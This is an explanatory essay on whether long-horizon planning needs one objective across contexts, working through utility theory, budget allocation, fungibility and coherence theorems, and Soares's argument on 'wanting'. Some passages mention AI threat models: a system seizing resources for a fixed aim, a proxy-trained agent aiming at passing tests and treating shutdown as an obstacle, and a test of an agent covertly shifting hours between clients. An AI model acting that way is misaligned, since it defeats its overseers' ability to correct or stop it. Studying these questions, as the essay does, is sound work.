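# Does long-horizon planning require one objective that holds in every context?

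## What the claim says and what counts as a context

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for results that arrive much later, with many steps in between. A chess player does it over forty moves and a building contractor over a year. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that an agent good at it, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, must judge everything it does by one standard of value that stays the same as its circumstances change. Much of the interest in this claim comes from AI safety, because an AI system that works towards one fixed aim everywhere may have reason to seize resources for that aim whatever job people give it. A system that takes up a new aim with each job looks less dangerous, though people dispute whether it would stay that way.

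### A six-month project

Suppose an agent has from January to the end of June to replace a small company's billing system. It has to copy the customer records out of the old database, write the module that produces invoices, get the result through a security review and leave a manual behind. The work takes about 120 sessions and has a single budget of 1,000 hours. Nearly everything about the agent's situation changes over those months, including what it is working on, what it knows and how many hours remain. The obvious candidate for something that stays the same is the ranking of possible finished projects from best to worst.

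An *objective* is a standard that ranks complete outcomes. A complete outcome includes what the company ends up with, when, and at what cost. For this company, a working system in June ranks above the same system in August, which ranks above no system. A *utility function* assigns numbers to the outcomes that reflect this ranking, such as 100, 60 and 0.

The numbers assigned to outcomes start to matter when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a June finish is worth 100, an August finish 60 and no finish 0. A bold plan has a 70% chance of finishing in June and otherwise produces nothing, while a cautious plan has a 40% chance of June and a 60% chance of August. Weighting each value by its probability gives the bold plan 70 and the cautious plan 40 + 36 = 76. If August is worth only 40, the cautious plan drops to 64 and the bold plan scores higher, although the order of the three outcomes is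 the same. So an objective for an uncertain project has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. The overall scale is still arbitrary. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to utility theory written for the website Arbital, points out that doubling every utility leaves behaviour unchanged.

A *subgoal* is an intermediate result that the agent pursues because it helps with the larger task, such as getting the records copied. *Explicit-Implicit Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks with Sparse Reward* (2023) formalizes this with a function that takes the current state and the final goal and returns the next subgoal. Since the state is one of the inputs, the subgoal can change at every step while the final goal stays the same.

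A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. For example, "if a test fails, repair it before writing anything new" could be part of a policy. Policies are used in a standard model of sequential decisions, the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. In a software project, the state would list the parts that work, the hours left and the date, and spending an afternoon on the invoice module might give a 30% chance of finishing it.

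Two more terms describe how plans compare goal by goal. Suppose plan A delivers 8 invoice features and 95% of the records, plan B delivers 8 features and 90%, and plan C delivers 10 features and 80%. Plan B is *dominated*, because A does as well on features and better on records. If these are the only plans, A and C are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no plan dominates either of them. Choosing between A and C requires a further judgement about how many records a feature is worth.

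A *context* is the set of circumstances in which the agent makes a choice: the task, the current subgoal, the work session and the information available. On 9 March, in session 43, the agent is copying records and has just learned that one in thirty is corrupt. The context is different by session 44, and it changes much more when the billing system is finished and another client wants something else. Writers on AI usually mean the larger kind of change. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of the arguments that AI systems will come to scheme against people, calls preferences context-independent when their content does not substantially change from one training episode to the next, so that a system that values diamonds in one episode values them in the others. Showing that the objective must stay the same from session 43 to session 44 is therefore not enough to show that it must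 stay the same when the client changes.

### Changing priorities under one ranking

An agent can completely reverse its priorities without changing its objective. Suppose the company's accountant wants a draft of the manual for a Friday meeting. The draft is worth 10 if it arrives before Friday and nothing afterwards. Repairing a certain bug is worth 4 whenever it happens, and each job takes a day. On Thursday the agent should write the draft first and repair the bug later, for a total of 14. If it starts with the bug, the draft will be late and the total will be 4. If the draft is still unwritten on Saturday, the agent should repair the bug, because the repair is still worth 4 and the draft is now worth nothing. The same ranking of outcomes applies on both days: draft in time and bug repaired (14), draft in time only (10), bug repaired only (4), neither (0). The agent's priorities change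 because the top two outcomes are no longer possible by Saturday.

Someone who recorded only "draft" and "repair", without dates, would think the agent's preference had flipped. New information can also make a preference appear to flip. If the accountant cancels the meeting on Wednesday, the agent should drop the draft that day, because it no longer leads to anything the company values.

Suppose instead that the agent's objective really changes. On Monday it spends two hours collecting figures that only the draft needs. On Thursday, although nobody has cancelled anything, it repairs the bug and lets the draft lapse. By skipping the figures, it could have had the same result with two more hours left. No ranking that gives those hours any value recommends both collecting the figures on Monday and letting the draft lapse on Thursday.

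So steady behaviour can be weaker evidence of a fixed objective than shifting behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B steered through small text mazes one move at a time. In one maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door before it could reach the goal square, and it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. If its fixed objective had been only to reach the goal square, it would have had no reason to go out of its way for the key once the door was gone, and its behaviour would have changed. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the pull towards the key comes from training, where keys usually go with progress in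 games.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that some standard, here called a *task-long objective*, stays fixed for the length of one task. Under this claim, the standard could be kept anywhere, including in the contract for the billing system.

A stronger claim is that the agent itself must hold the standard. A program with no memory between sessions might read the contract and the previous day's log each morning, work for some hours and write a new log. The contract, rather than the program, would then preserve the standard from January to June. A project manager could also preserve it by choosing each day's subgoal for an agent that judges only that day's work. The stronger claim holds only if the agent would keep working towards a good result in June without the contract or the manager.

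The strongest claim is that the same standard, a *cross-task objective*, governs all the agent's tasks. In the form that worries writers on AI, the agent also keeps this standard as it moves from one task to another. In Gillen and MacDermott's exchange *Context-dependent consequentialism*, MacDermott contrasts a system that works towards one goal in all contexts with a system that can work capably towards goals but takes them from the context. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives an example of the second kind, a model that gets its user to a meeting next Thursday by setting reminders and preventing clashes, and in another episode investigates a scientific question. Both aims extend beyond the episode, but both could come from the prompt (the user's instructions) rather than from the weights (the numbers that training leaves in the model).

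The strongest claim is substantive only if the agent's objective ranks the results themselves, whoever asked for them, so that a gain in one task can outweigh a loss in another. If the description of an outcome can include the client's request, then almost any obedient agent has a single cross-task objective, which is to do whatever the client asked. "Asked for invoices, got invoices" and "asked for a proof, got a proof" can both sit at the top of its ranking. But that objective gives the agent no reason to care about the invoices once its job is the proof, so this reading of the claim should be ruled out at the start.

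### Objectives in the agent and objectives read into its behaviour

A separate distinction is whether an objective is something the agent consults or a description that an observer fits to the agent's choices. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible plans, or other options, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The billing project could be run by a scheduling program that scores every possible schedule by the 100, 60 and 0 above and takes the best. It could also be run by a checklist that a firm has adjusted over a hundred past projects until projects run by it went well. On an ordinary project the two might produce the same schedule. Suppose the company then announces that August would suit it just as well as June. Somebody changes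 a 60 to 100 in the program and it reworks the whole plan, while the checklist still produces a rush for June.

Choices alone often don't determine a single objective. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuses every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 per life both fit his decisions, and he may never have thought of a price at all.

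If the observer may count anything as part of the outcome, then every agent has an objective. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that a creature that seems to waste money by trading in circles might care about the whole history of its trades, so any sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* avoids this problem by specifying beforehand what the utility covers. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. If only the final state counts, this policy is optimal only when all final states are equally good, because the agent chooses X over Y when it starts in X and Y over X when it starts in Y. If each step along the way can also be rewarded, the same policy is optimal for an agent that likes sitting still. For the billing project, it seems fair to count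 what the company has, the date on which it got it and the hours left over. Fixing that list makes it possible for an agent's choices to fit no objective, and without that possibility the claim would be meaningless.

Looking inside the agent gives only limited help. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probes found the true goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the maze, but also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, as one would expect if the model acted on an inaccurate internal map. But overwriting the activity in a single layer at the positions they tested did not change the model's moves. Overwriting all layers at once did, but only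 at certain places in the text, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. The prompt also spelled out the maze and the task, and decoding a goal location from the model's activity does not show that the model has its own ranking of outcomes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either method can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because much of the same behaviour fits different goals, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion may go too far for a narrow question, such as whether an agent still works toward a June delivery after a setback in April, which anyone can test by causing the setback. But it is a serious problem for the cross-task claim, because whether two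 tasks share a goal depends on how finely the observer describes the goal.

### The arguments, and what would refute each claim

Five arguments push towards a fixed objective:

- Shared budget: if an agent's spending on several goals fits no consistent set of relative values (economists would speak of shadow prices), then, according to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, some other use of the same money would give it more of one thing and no less of the rest.
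- Distant outcomes: in the setting of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an agent that acts early only for the sake of a final state cannot choose X over Y from one position and Y over X from another, unless it loses value or the two are equally good.
- Consistency over time: *Why you must maximize expected utility* treats the axioms of decision theory as the conditions for steering the future in "a consistent direction", where a change of direction can undo work the agent has already paid for.
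- Persistence: long tasks keep producing surprises, and an agent that wanders off to a new target after each one will miss the target it started with, as Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*.
- Reflection: an agent able to examine its own aims will not leave them dependent on context for long, which is Gillen's side of the exchange with MacDermott.

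Refuting the weakest claim would require an agent that reliably delivers billing systems despite varied setbacks, while its choices between January and June fit no single standard for the finished project. One lucky delivery would not be enough, nor would an agent that only changes subgoals. An agent that accepts any system that passes ten tests, or that leaves plans A and C unranked without treating them as equally good, is an intermediate case. It keeps a fixed standard that falls short of a full ranking, so it counts against a demanding version of the claim but is consistent with a modest one.

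Testing the claim about the agent itself requires changing the contract. An experimenter could replace it in March with a contract for a different system and see whether the agent takes up the new job without resistance and, in a separate run, remove the contract and see whether the work loses its direction. If both happen, and the project still succeeds when left undisturbed, the standard guiding the work was in the contract. The agent contributed a settled habit of reading contracts and acting on them, but that habit alone gives it no reason to prefer one billing system to another.

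Strong evidence against the cross-task claim would be an agent that completes many long tasks, each under its own objective that lasts for the whole task, and never gives up anything in one task to benefit another. To test for this, one could offer the agent a chance to move 50 hours unnoticed from the billing project to a second client's project, where they would do far more good. An agent with one objective covering both results should accept if the gain is large enough, while an agent with a separate objective for each task has no reason to.

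A single capable agent of this kind would refute the claim that long-horizon planning *requires* one objective everywhere. It would be less evidence against the weaker claim that training tends to produce such objectives. Soares claims a correlation in his title. By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps bringing about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it.

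## Dividing one budget among several subgoals

The billing project has 1,000 hours in total, and an hour spent on the manual can't also go into the invoice module. Shared resources like these provide the most concrete argument for a common standard, because when an agent divides them inconsistently among its subgoals, an observer can often identify the waste without judging what the agent should want.

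### The hospital administrator

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* using Robert, the hospital administrator mentioned earlier. Robert has $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save 3 lives, or about $33,000 per life. A liver for Johnny, a five-year-old, costs $1,000,000 and will save 1 life. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and will save an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life. Robert doesn't care about money for its own sake, and he counts every life equally.

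Suppose Robert has paid for the liver and refused the dialysis machine. By swapping them, he would save three lives instead of one and have $900,000 left over. As long as the options are small compared with the budget, he can make a similar swap whenever he has accepted something that costs more per life than something he refused. Once he has made all such swaps, everything he has accepted costs less per life than everything he has refused, and some limit, perhaps $500,000 per life, separates the two groups. If the hospital then lost half its money, Robert would have to lower that limit, perhaps to $200,000, even though he cares about lives as much as before.

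Yudkowsky took Robert's dilemma from a psychology experiment. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people were morally outraged by trade-offs that put a money value on something sacred. Robert may well feel the same and refuse to think of a price, but his choices would still be consistent with one.

If Robert cares more about children than about old people, the number of lives saved no longer measures how well he has done. Yudkowsky uses fruit to illustrate choices involving several goods. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her last only if it is worth at most 3. Whatever the right value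 of an orange is, she lost apples because she changed that value between trades.

### Equal returns on the last hour

Steve Omohundro calls a closely related idea the "resource balance principle". In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he asks how to divide the space in a human body between the heart and the lungs, since each works better when it is bigger. If a little more heart would help the whole person more than the same amount of lung, the designer should take space from the lungs until the two gains are equal. Omohundro applies the principle to blocks of code, hardware, the subgroups of a group, and memories. For example, a system should store in full what it learned from meeting a tiger, and compress or forget what is less likely to help it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he also applies the principle to the effort that goes into different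 mathematical theorems.

The principle can't by itself show that an agent needs a common standard, because comparing the value of a little more heart with that of a little more lung already requires one. Omohundro assumes an agent has a utility function, which he defends on other grounds, and works out how the agent would divide its resources. The hospital argument goes the other way, from the absence of waste to the existence of a standard.

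The principle itself follows from a short calculation. Let f(x) be the value of spending x hours on one subgoal and g(y) the value of spending y hours on another, with x + y = B, the budget. Suppose that returns diminish, so that each further hour on a subgoal adds less than the one before. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number λ to the budget and looks for the point where

L = f(x) + g(y) + λ(B − x − y)

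stops changing as x and y vary. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives f′(x) = λ and g′(y) = λ. The last hour on each subgoal must therefore add the same amount. If it didn't, moving an hour from the less useful place to the more useful one would raise the total. (A subgoal that gets no time at all is an exception, since even its first hour may be worth less than λ.)

The number λ is the shadow price of an hour, which is the rate at which the total rises when the budget grows slightly. This rate is the same whichever subgoal gets the extra time.

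Suppose x hours on the first subgoal return 8√x and y hours on the second return 6√y. The best split makes the derivatives, 4/√x and 3/√y, equal. This means √x/√y = 4/3, so 64% of the time should go to the first subgoal and 36% to the second. With 100 hours, the split is 64 and 36, the total return is 8 × 8 + 6 × 6 = 100, and the shadow price is 4/8 = 0.5. With 25 hours, the split is 16 and 9, the total return is 8 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 50, and the shadow price is 4/4 = 1.

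The value of an extra hour has doubled, although the objective is still the sum of the two returns. If somebody offers the agent a third job that takes an hour and adds 0.7 to the total, it should accept when it has 100 hours and refuse when it has 25. An observer who saw only the two answers might conclude that the agent had stopped caring about the third job.

### What a bad split costs

An agent that ignores all this and splits 100 hours evenly gets 14 × √50, or about 99, which is 1% less than the best split gives. If it reverses the best shares, spending 36 hours on the first subgoal and 64 on the second, it still gets 48 + 48 = 96. Near the best split, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error: being 14 hours off lowers the total by about 1, and being 28 hours off lowers it by 4. If calculating the best split takes two hours, the remaining 98 hours give 10 × √98, exactly what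 an even split of 100 hours gives. So an agent that would need more than two hours for the calculation should split the time evenly.

The waste is much larger when the options differ as much as Robert's do. In a report for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tammy Tengs describes a study that she and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis did on 185 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. These cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1,230,000 years. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. At those prices, moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would gain about 190 years of life and lose about three days.

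Some of that apparent waste may have bought benefits other than the years of life the study counted, such as fewer injuries and a cleaner environment. For ten of the measures, Tengs also compared several ways of spending the same $210 million. Actual spending saved 7,645 years of life, and ranking by cost-effectiveness would have saved 9,325. Starting with the measures that affect the most people would have saved about 8,999, or 97% of the best figure, without anyone having to calculate the cost per year of life saved.

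Recent language models can also be poor at dividing a budget. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models several problems to solve with one shared compute budget. When the budget was moderately tight and the models had no tools, three of the six did worse with their own division than with an equal one. Neither a larger budget nor access to tools consistently closed the gap. The comparison uses the models' performance on single problems as its baseline, so the shortfall lies in deciding which problems deserve the effort.

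*ZEBRA* (2026) uses a separate controller to divide the budget. For each phase of a coding job (planning, decomposing, implementing and refining), a language model estimates how performance would rise with spending. The controller then applies the equal-returns condition through a method called water-filling, which in effect adds money wherever a little more would help most until the returns are equal. On 150 coding problems, this did better than asking a language model to divide the budget directly, and the advantage was larger when money was tighter. Consistent allocation evidently helps, but the component that compares the phases is separate from the ones that do the work, which could equally well respond to a price that the controller announced. The result therefore gives more support to the claim that some standard must cover the task than to the claim that the worker must hold that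 standard.

### Two sessions with different weights

The hours in these examples belong to a single context. A second example helps show whether the standard must also stay the same across contexts. Suppose an agent has two sessions of 100 hours each. In each session, x hours on A produce √x units of A, and the remaining hours produce √(100 − x) units of B. If the agent cares only about A in the first session and only about B in the second, it finishes with 10 units of each. An even split in both sessions would have produced √50 + √50, or about 14.1, units of each, so the agent's overall plan is dominated even though it did the best it could in each session by the standard it had at the time.

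The loss is smaller when the relative value of the goods changes less. If A counts twice as much as B in the first session and half as much in the second, the best splits are 80 to 20 and then 20 to 80. Over the two sessions, these give √80 + √20, or about 13.4, of each good. That is only 5% less than the 14.1 of each from an even split in both sessions, even though the relative value of A falls by a factor of four between them.

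The loss comes from diminishing returns. An agent that concentrates on A in the first session spends its later hours adding very little A, when a few hours on B would have added a lot of B. With linear returns, say a tenth of a unit per hour for either good in either session, alternating and splitting evenly both produce 10 of A and 10 of B, so changing the weights causes no loss.

The example also assumes that outputs can be added across sessions, so that ten units of A from the first session and none from the second are as good as five from each. This is roughly right for the invoice features of one billing system, but much less clear for features delivered to two different companies.

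If the agent can move its budget between contexts, changing weights can be wasteful even when the outputs aren't added together and returns are linear. Suppose an agent runs projects for two clients, with 50 hours for each, and every transfer of 20 hours loses 2 in the handover. While working on the first project, the agent cares only about that one, so it takes 20 hours from the second. The projects now have 68 and 30 hours. The next day, it works on the second project and takes 20 hours back, leaving both with 48. Without the transfers, each would still have 50. Alice made the same mistake with fruit. The agent could avoid it by using one standard for both projects, but a rule against moving hours between clients would work just as well.

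An agent that changes the weights on its subgoals between contexts gets a dominated result if the outputs add up across contexts and returns diminish, or if it moves a shared budget back and forth at a loss. If neither condition holds, the agent can use different weights in each context without wasting anything.

### Lumpy options, separate budgets and slack

None of the examples so far is a general proof, and Yudkowsky describes his own as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. *A fungibility theorem* states one. Suppose an agent cares about several values and can score every available policy on each of them. Suppose also that for any two policies and any odds, there is a policy whose scores are the average of theirs, weighted by those odds. If the scores are expected values, the agent can get such a policy by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two. Then every Pareto-efficient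 policy maximises some weighted sum of the scores, with no negative weights. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the agent trades one value for the other.

The *proof of fungibility theorem* can be drawn on a graph when there are only two values. Each policy is a point, with its score on the first value on the horizontal axis and its score on the second on the vertical axis. Because policies can be mixed, the region of available points has no dents. If a policy is efficient, no available point lies both above and to the right of it, where points score higher on both values. A straight line through the policy's point therefore separates the available points from those that beat it on both values, and the line's slope gives the weights. If the line falls by 2 for every step of 1 to the right, one unit of the first value counts as much as 2 units of the second.

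Without mixing, the set of available points may not be convex, so an efficient plan may not be optimal under any fixed linear weights. Suppose the billing agent has only three plans, which score 10 on features and 0 on records, 0 on features and 10 on records, or 4 on both. The balanced plan is efficient because neither of the others matches it on both goals. But no fixed weights select it, because if the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme plans scores at least 5 and the balanced plan scores 4. A fair coin toss between the extremes would average 5 on each goal. A company that needs both features and records to send a single invoice would still prefer the balanced plan. A stable ranking, such as one based on the lower of the two scores, could express that preference, so the company can have a fixed objective without fixed linear weights.

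Yudkowsky himself raises the problem of lumpy options, which can't be funded in part. Robert has only $100 million, so he can't fund a programme that would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it costs only $2,000 per life. If he has $4 million left and the next option saves 15 lives for $5 million, he may have to settle for one that saves 8 for $4 million, at a worse price per life.

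In a small enough problem, the best choices can fail to fit any single cutoff for value per hour. Suppose an agent has 10 hours and is offered three jobs: one takes 6 hours and is worth 9, another takes 5 hours and is worth 7, and the last takes 5 hours and is worth 6. The best choice is the two five-hour jobs, for a total of 13. The agent therefore refuses a job worth 1.5 an hour and accepts one worth 1.2. An observer looking for a consistent cutoff would call this incoherent, although the agent has maximised a single fixed objective, the total value of the jobs it does.

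*Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, a 1963 paper by Hugh Everett, shows that Lagrange multipliers work even when returns aren't smooth. Any solution the method finds is optimal for the budget it uses, but the method may not find one for every budget. For all-or-nothing projects, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows that the method finds an optimal plan only if the plan lies at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. This limit matters less as the projects get smaller relative to the budget. With 1,000 hours and jobs of five hours each, choosing jobs in order of value per hour falls short of the best plan by less than the value of one job.

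Separate budgets limit the argument more seriously. If the database specialist can't write the manual and the writer can't work on the database, the project has two pools of hours, and an extra hour can be worth more in one than in the other. Nobody can move hours between the pools, so the way they are divided doesn't show how the agent values databases and manuals. This was partly true of the American life-saving measures, which were funded by both government and private spending. No single administrator could have moved all the money, so the low total is weak evidence that any one agency spent inconsistently.

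The argument also needs a scarce budget. Suppose the subgoals again have returns 8√x and 6√y, but the first brings nothing more after 64 hours and the second nothing more after 36. With 200 hours available, any split that gives the first at least 64 and the second at least 36 yields the maximum total return of 100. The other 100 hours are slack, so the agent can divide them by habit or at random, and the shadow price of an hour is zero. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, has remarked that a system which steers towards a goal need not be very coherent if it has ample resources and can reach the goal without using them efficiently. A rich agent might buy Alice's apples and oranges at arbitrary prices and still have all the fruit it wanted.

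How often AI systems will have slack depends on their goals. Omohundro argues that almost any goal benefits from more space, time, matter and energy. He allows that designers could build limits on resource use into a system's goals, but expects the system to face pressure to acquire more anyway. He seems right that no budget is ever large enough for a goal like winning as many chess games as possible. The billing system is different, because beyond some point further hours add almost nothing the company would notice. An agent that aims at set thresholds also doesn't need exchange rates once it has met those thresholds.

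An inconsistent agent may also never be corrected. Omohundro describes a male bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. He points out that evolution makes animals rational only in the situations that actually occur. By the same reasoning, training on tasks with generous budgets would put little pressure on a system to spend consistently. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become more broadly rational, because they can look for their weaknesses before any situation exposes them. But finding and removing a weakness also takes resources, and the gain can be as small as 1%, as in the even split of 100 hours.

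### Which weights, and for how long

Where the theorem's conditions hold, efficiency guarantees that some weights fit the agent's policy, but it doesn't determine which ones. An agent can be efficient whether it values a feature at two pages of the manual or at fifty. *A fungibility theorem* shows that some weighted sums would serve all of an inconsistent agent's values better, without specifying which one to use. An addendum adds that the set of suitable sums depends on the agent's beliefs, so weights that look like an improvement today might not have looked like one yesterday.

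Even within one task, fixed weights can be a mistake if an agent serves people who disagree about the facts. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when people share the same beliefs, an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that when their beliefs differ, the weights should instead shift towards whoever predicted events better.

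To see why, suppose the company has two owners who each want their own features. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that sales will rise, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance that they will fall. As before, spending x of the 100 hours on the first owner's features produces √x for that owner and leaves √(100 − x) for the second. An even split gives each owner 7.1. The agent can instead wait for the sales figures and then give the owner who guessed right four times the weight of the other. That owner gets 94 hours, which produce 9.7, and the other gets 6 hours, which produce 2.4. Each owner sees an 80% chance of being right, so each expects 0.8 × 9.7 + 0.2 × 2.4, or about 8.2. Both would therefore agree in advance to let the weights shift. The gain depends entirely on their disagreement, so an agent with a single set of beliefs has no such reason to shift its weights.

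The claim that weights must carry over from one task to the next needs a separate argument. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* objects that a decision procedure can choose an efficient option from every set and still need different weights for different sets. Some standard rules for bargaining between two people behave this way.

Suppose an agent can deliver either 6 features and 4 reports or 4 features and 7 reports to one client. To another client it can deliver either 4 features and 6 reports or 7 features and 4 reports. It delivers 6 features and 4 reports to the first client, and 4 features and 6 reports to the second. Neither choice is worse than its alternative in both features and reports. But the first makes sense only if a feature is worth at least one and a half reports, and the second only if a feature is worth at most two-thirds of a report. In total the agent delivers 10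 features and 10 reports, while the two options it rejected would have delivered 11 of each.

Whether the agent has wasted anything depends on who receives the results. If both clients are branches of one company that can share features and reports freely, it has wasted one feature and one report. If they are strangers with different needs, each may have got exactly what it wanted, and neither cares that the combined total could have been higher. A reply in the same discussion is that an agent will need one set of weights after all if it considers in advance all the sets of options it might face and judges its whole procedure by the expected totals. That is correct for an agent that cares about those totals. But such an agent already has a cross-task objective, which doesn't come from the need to spend each client's budget efficiently.

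## Reaching the same outcome from many situations

An agent could divide its 1,000 hours perfectly in January and still deliver nothing in June, because its plan doesn't cover surprises such as the old database being corrupt or the security reviewer resigning in April. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an agent gets through a long series of such surprises only if it keeps pursuing the same outcome.

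### Soares's argument

Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in 2023 to answer people who said language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds. He observed that AI systems were bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing, and that they showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. He thought these were more or less the same fact. The remark about long tasks is out of date, because language-model agents now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. But the argument doesn't depend on how weak the systems of 2023 were. If Soares is right, want-like behaviour should have grown along with performance.

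The argument starts from the number of ways a project can go wrong. If events can turn out in three ways at each of 20 points, a complete plan needs instructions for 3²⁰ sequences of events, or about 3.5 billion. A reader quotes an earlier remark by Soares about this in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Someone doing biological experiments can't decide in advance what to do after every possible series of results, and has to think about the actual results as they arrive. In the same way, the billing agent has to work out most of its responses to setbacks after they happen.

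Those responses must also lead to the same outcome. Suppose a project meets 40 serious setbacks, and the agent has a 95% chance of returning to its original target after each one. If nothing corrects it after it strays, its chance of still pursuing that target at the end is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. That chance rises to 67% if the agent returns 99% of the time, and to 96% if it returns 99.9% of the time. An agent that picks a new target after even one setback in twenty will therefore fail at most projects of this length, however good it is at solving each problem.

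If an agent does keep returning, Soares says that it wants its target "in the behaviorist sense", which concerns only what the agent does. In an example he paraphrases from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting of this kind comes in degrees. A chess program that wins no matter what its opponent plays already wants checkmate in this sense, though only on the board.

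Soares admits that the connection seems almost tautological to him, and part of it is. If wanting an outcome just means reliably bringing it about despite obstacles, then an agent that reliably delivers billing systems despite obstacles wants to deliver them, regardless of how it works internally. The claim that reliable success requires making new decisions toward the same target is informative. It seems right for most long projects, though an agent can prepare for some surprises in advance. If it keeps three backups of the database, for example, a crash requires hardly any new decisions. One commenter accepted the argument for planning, where events keep interfering, but doubted that it holds for design work.

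*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers some preliminary evidence that coping with surprises matters for long tasks. It tests the hypothesis that these tasks depend on more basic abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test taken from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. However, models that do better at one thing tend to do better at most things, so general ability could explain much of the correlation. A high score also doesn't show whether the target a model adapts towards comes from the model or from its instructions.

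Soares makes a second claim, which he says he argues for even less, that the target the system keeps returning to need not be the one its makers trained it on. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and those wants happened to leave them with many descendants. An alien observer might have concluded that humans wanted descendants, until humans invented birth control. Likewise, if passing the company's tests and working well always went together in a billing agent's training, the agent might aim at passing the tests instead of working well. Soares's warning about AI rests on this possibility, because a system that is very good at removing obstacles to the wrong target may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

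The human example also shows that persistence doesn't require a single target. The same person will work around one set of obstacles to have dinner and another to impress friends. Each target must last as long as the person pursues it, but they can pursue both persistently without a fixed rate for trading dinners against admiration.

### A theorem about final outcomes

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell study a related question in a setting simple enough for a proof. They use a Markov decision process without chance, so the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The process ends at a fixed time T. Each possible final state has a value, and nothing before T has any value of its own. The agent can see the whole state at every step, and its policy can depend on the state and the time.

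If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so uniform values can't distinguish good steering from bad. Under the theorem, some policies are optimal only for uniform values. These are exactly the policies whose choices form a chain of contradictions connecting every final state to every other.

The agent described earlier, which can go anywhere but always stays where it is, has this kind of policy because it chooses whichever state it starts in over all the others.

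The general proof works backwards from the end. Suppose three possible final states are worth 100, 60 and 0. A state one step before the end is worth the best result that the agent can still reach from it, so a state that leads only to the 60 or the 0 is worth 60. The same rule then gives the value of states two steps before the end, and so on back to the start:

V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1],

where the maximum covers every state S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value.

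Suppose the agent can move to either P or Q from two different states, and its policy moves to P from one and to Q from the other. If the policy is optimal, P must be worth at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as P, so they have the same value. Following the policy from P and from Q to the end leads to two final states, which must also have equal value because an optimal policy always achieves the full value of the state the agent is in. If contradictory choices require final states X and Y to be equal, and others require Y and Z to be equal, then X and Z must be equal too. Once such choices link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if every final state has the same value.

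The proof also has to show that every other policy is optimal for some non-uniform values. Wentworth and Lorell put final states into the same group if contradictory choices link them. When there is more than one group, the agent's remaining choices favour some groups over others without forming a cycle. They can therefore number the groups 1, 2, 3 and so on, from least to most favoured, and the policy is optimal if each final state's value is its group's number.

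This last step works only if circular choices also count as contradictions. Suppose an agent picks A when it can reach only A and B, B when it can reach only B and C, and C when it can reach only C and A. It has never reversed a choice between two outcomes, but its choices are consistent only with valuing all three equally.

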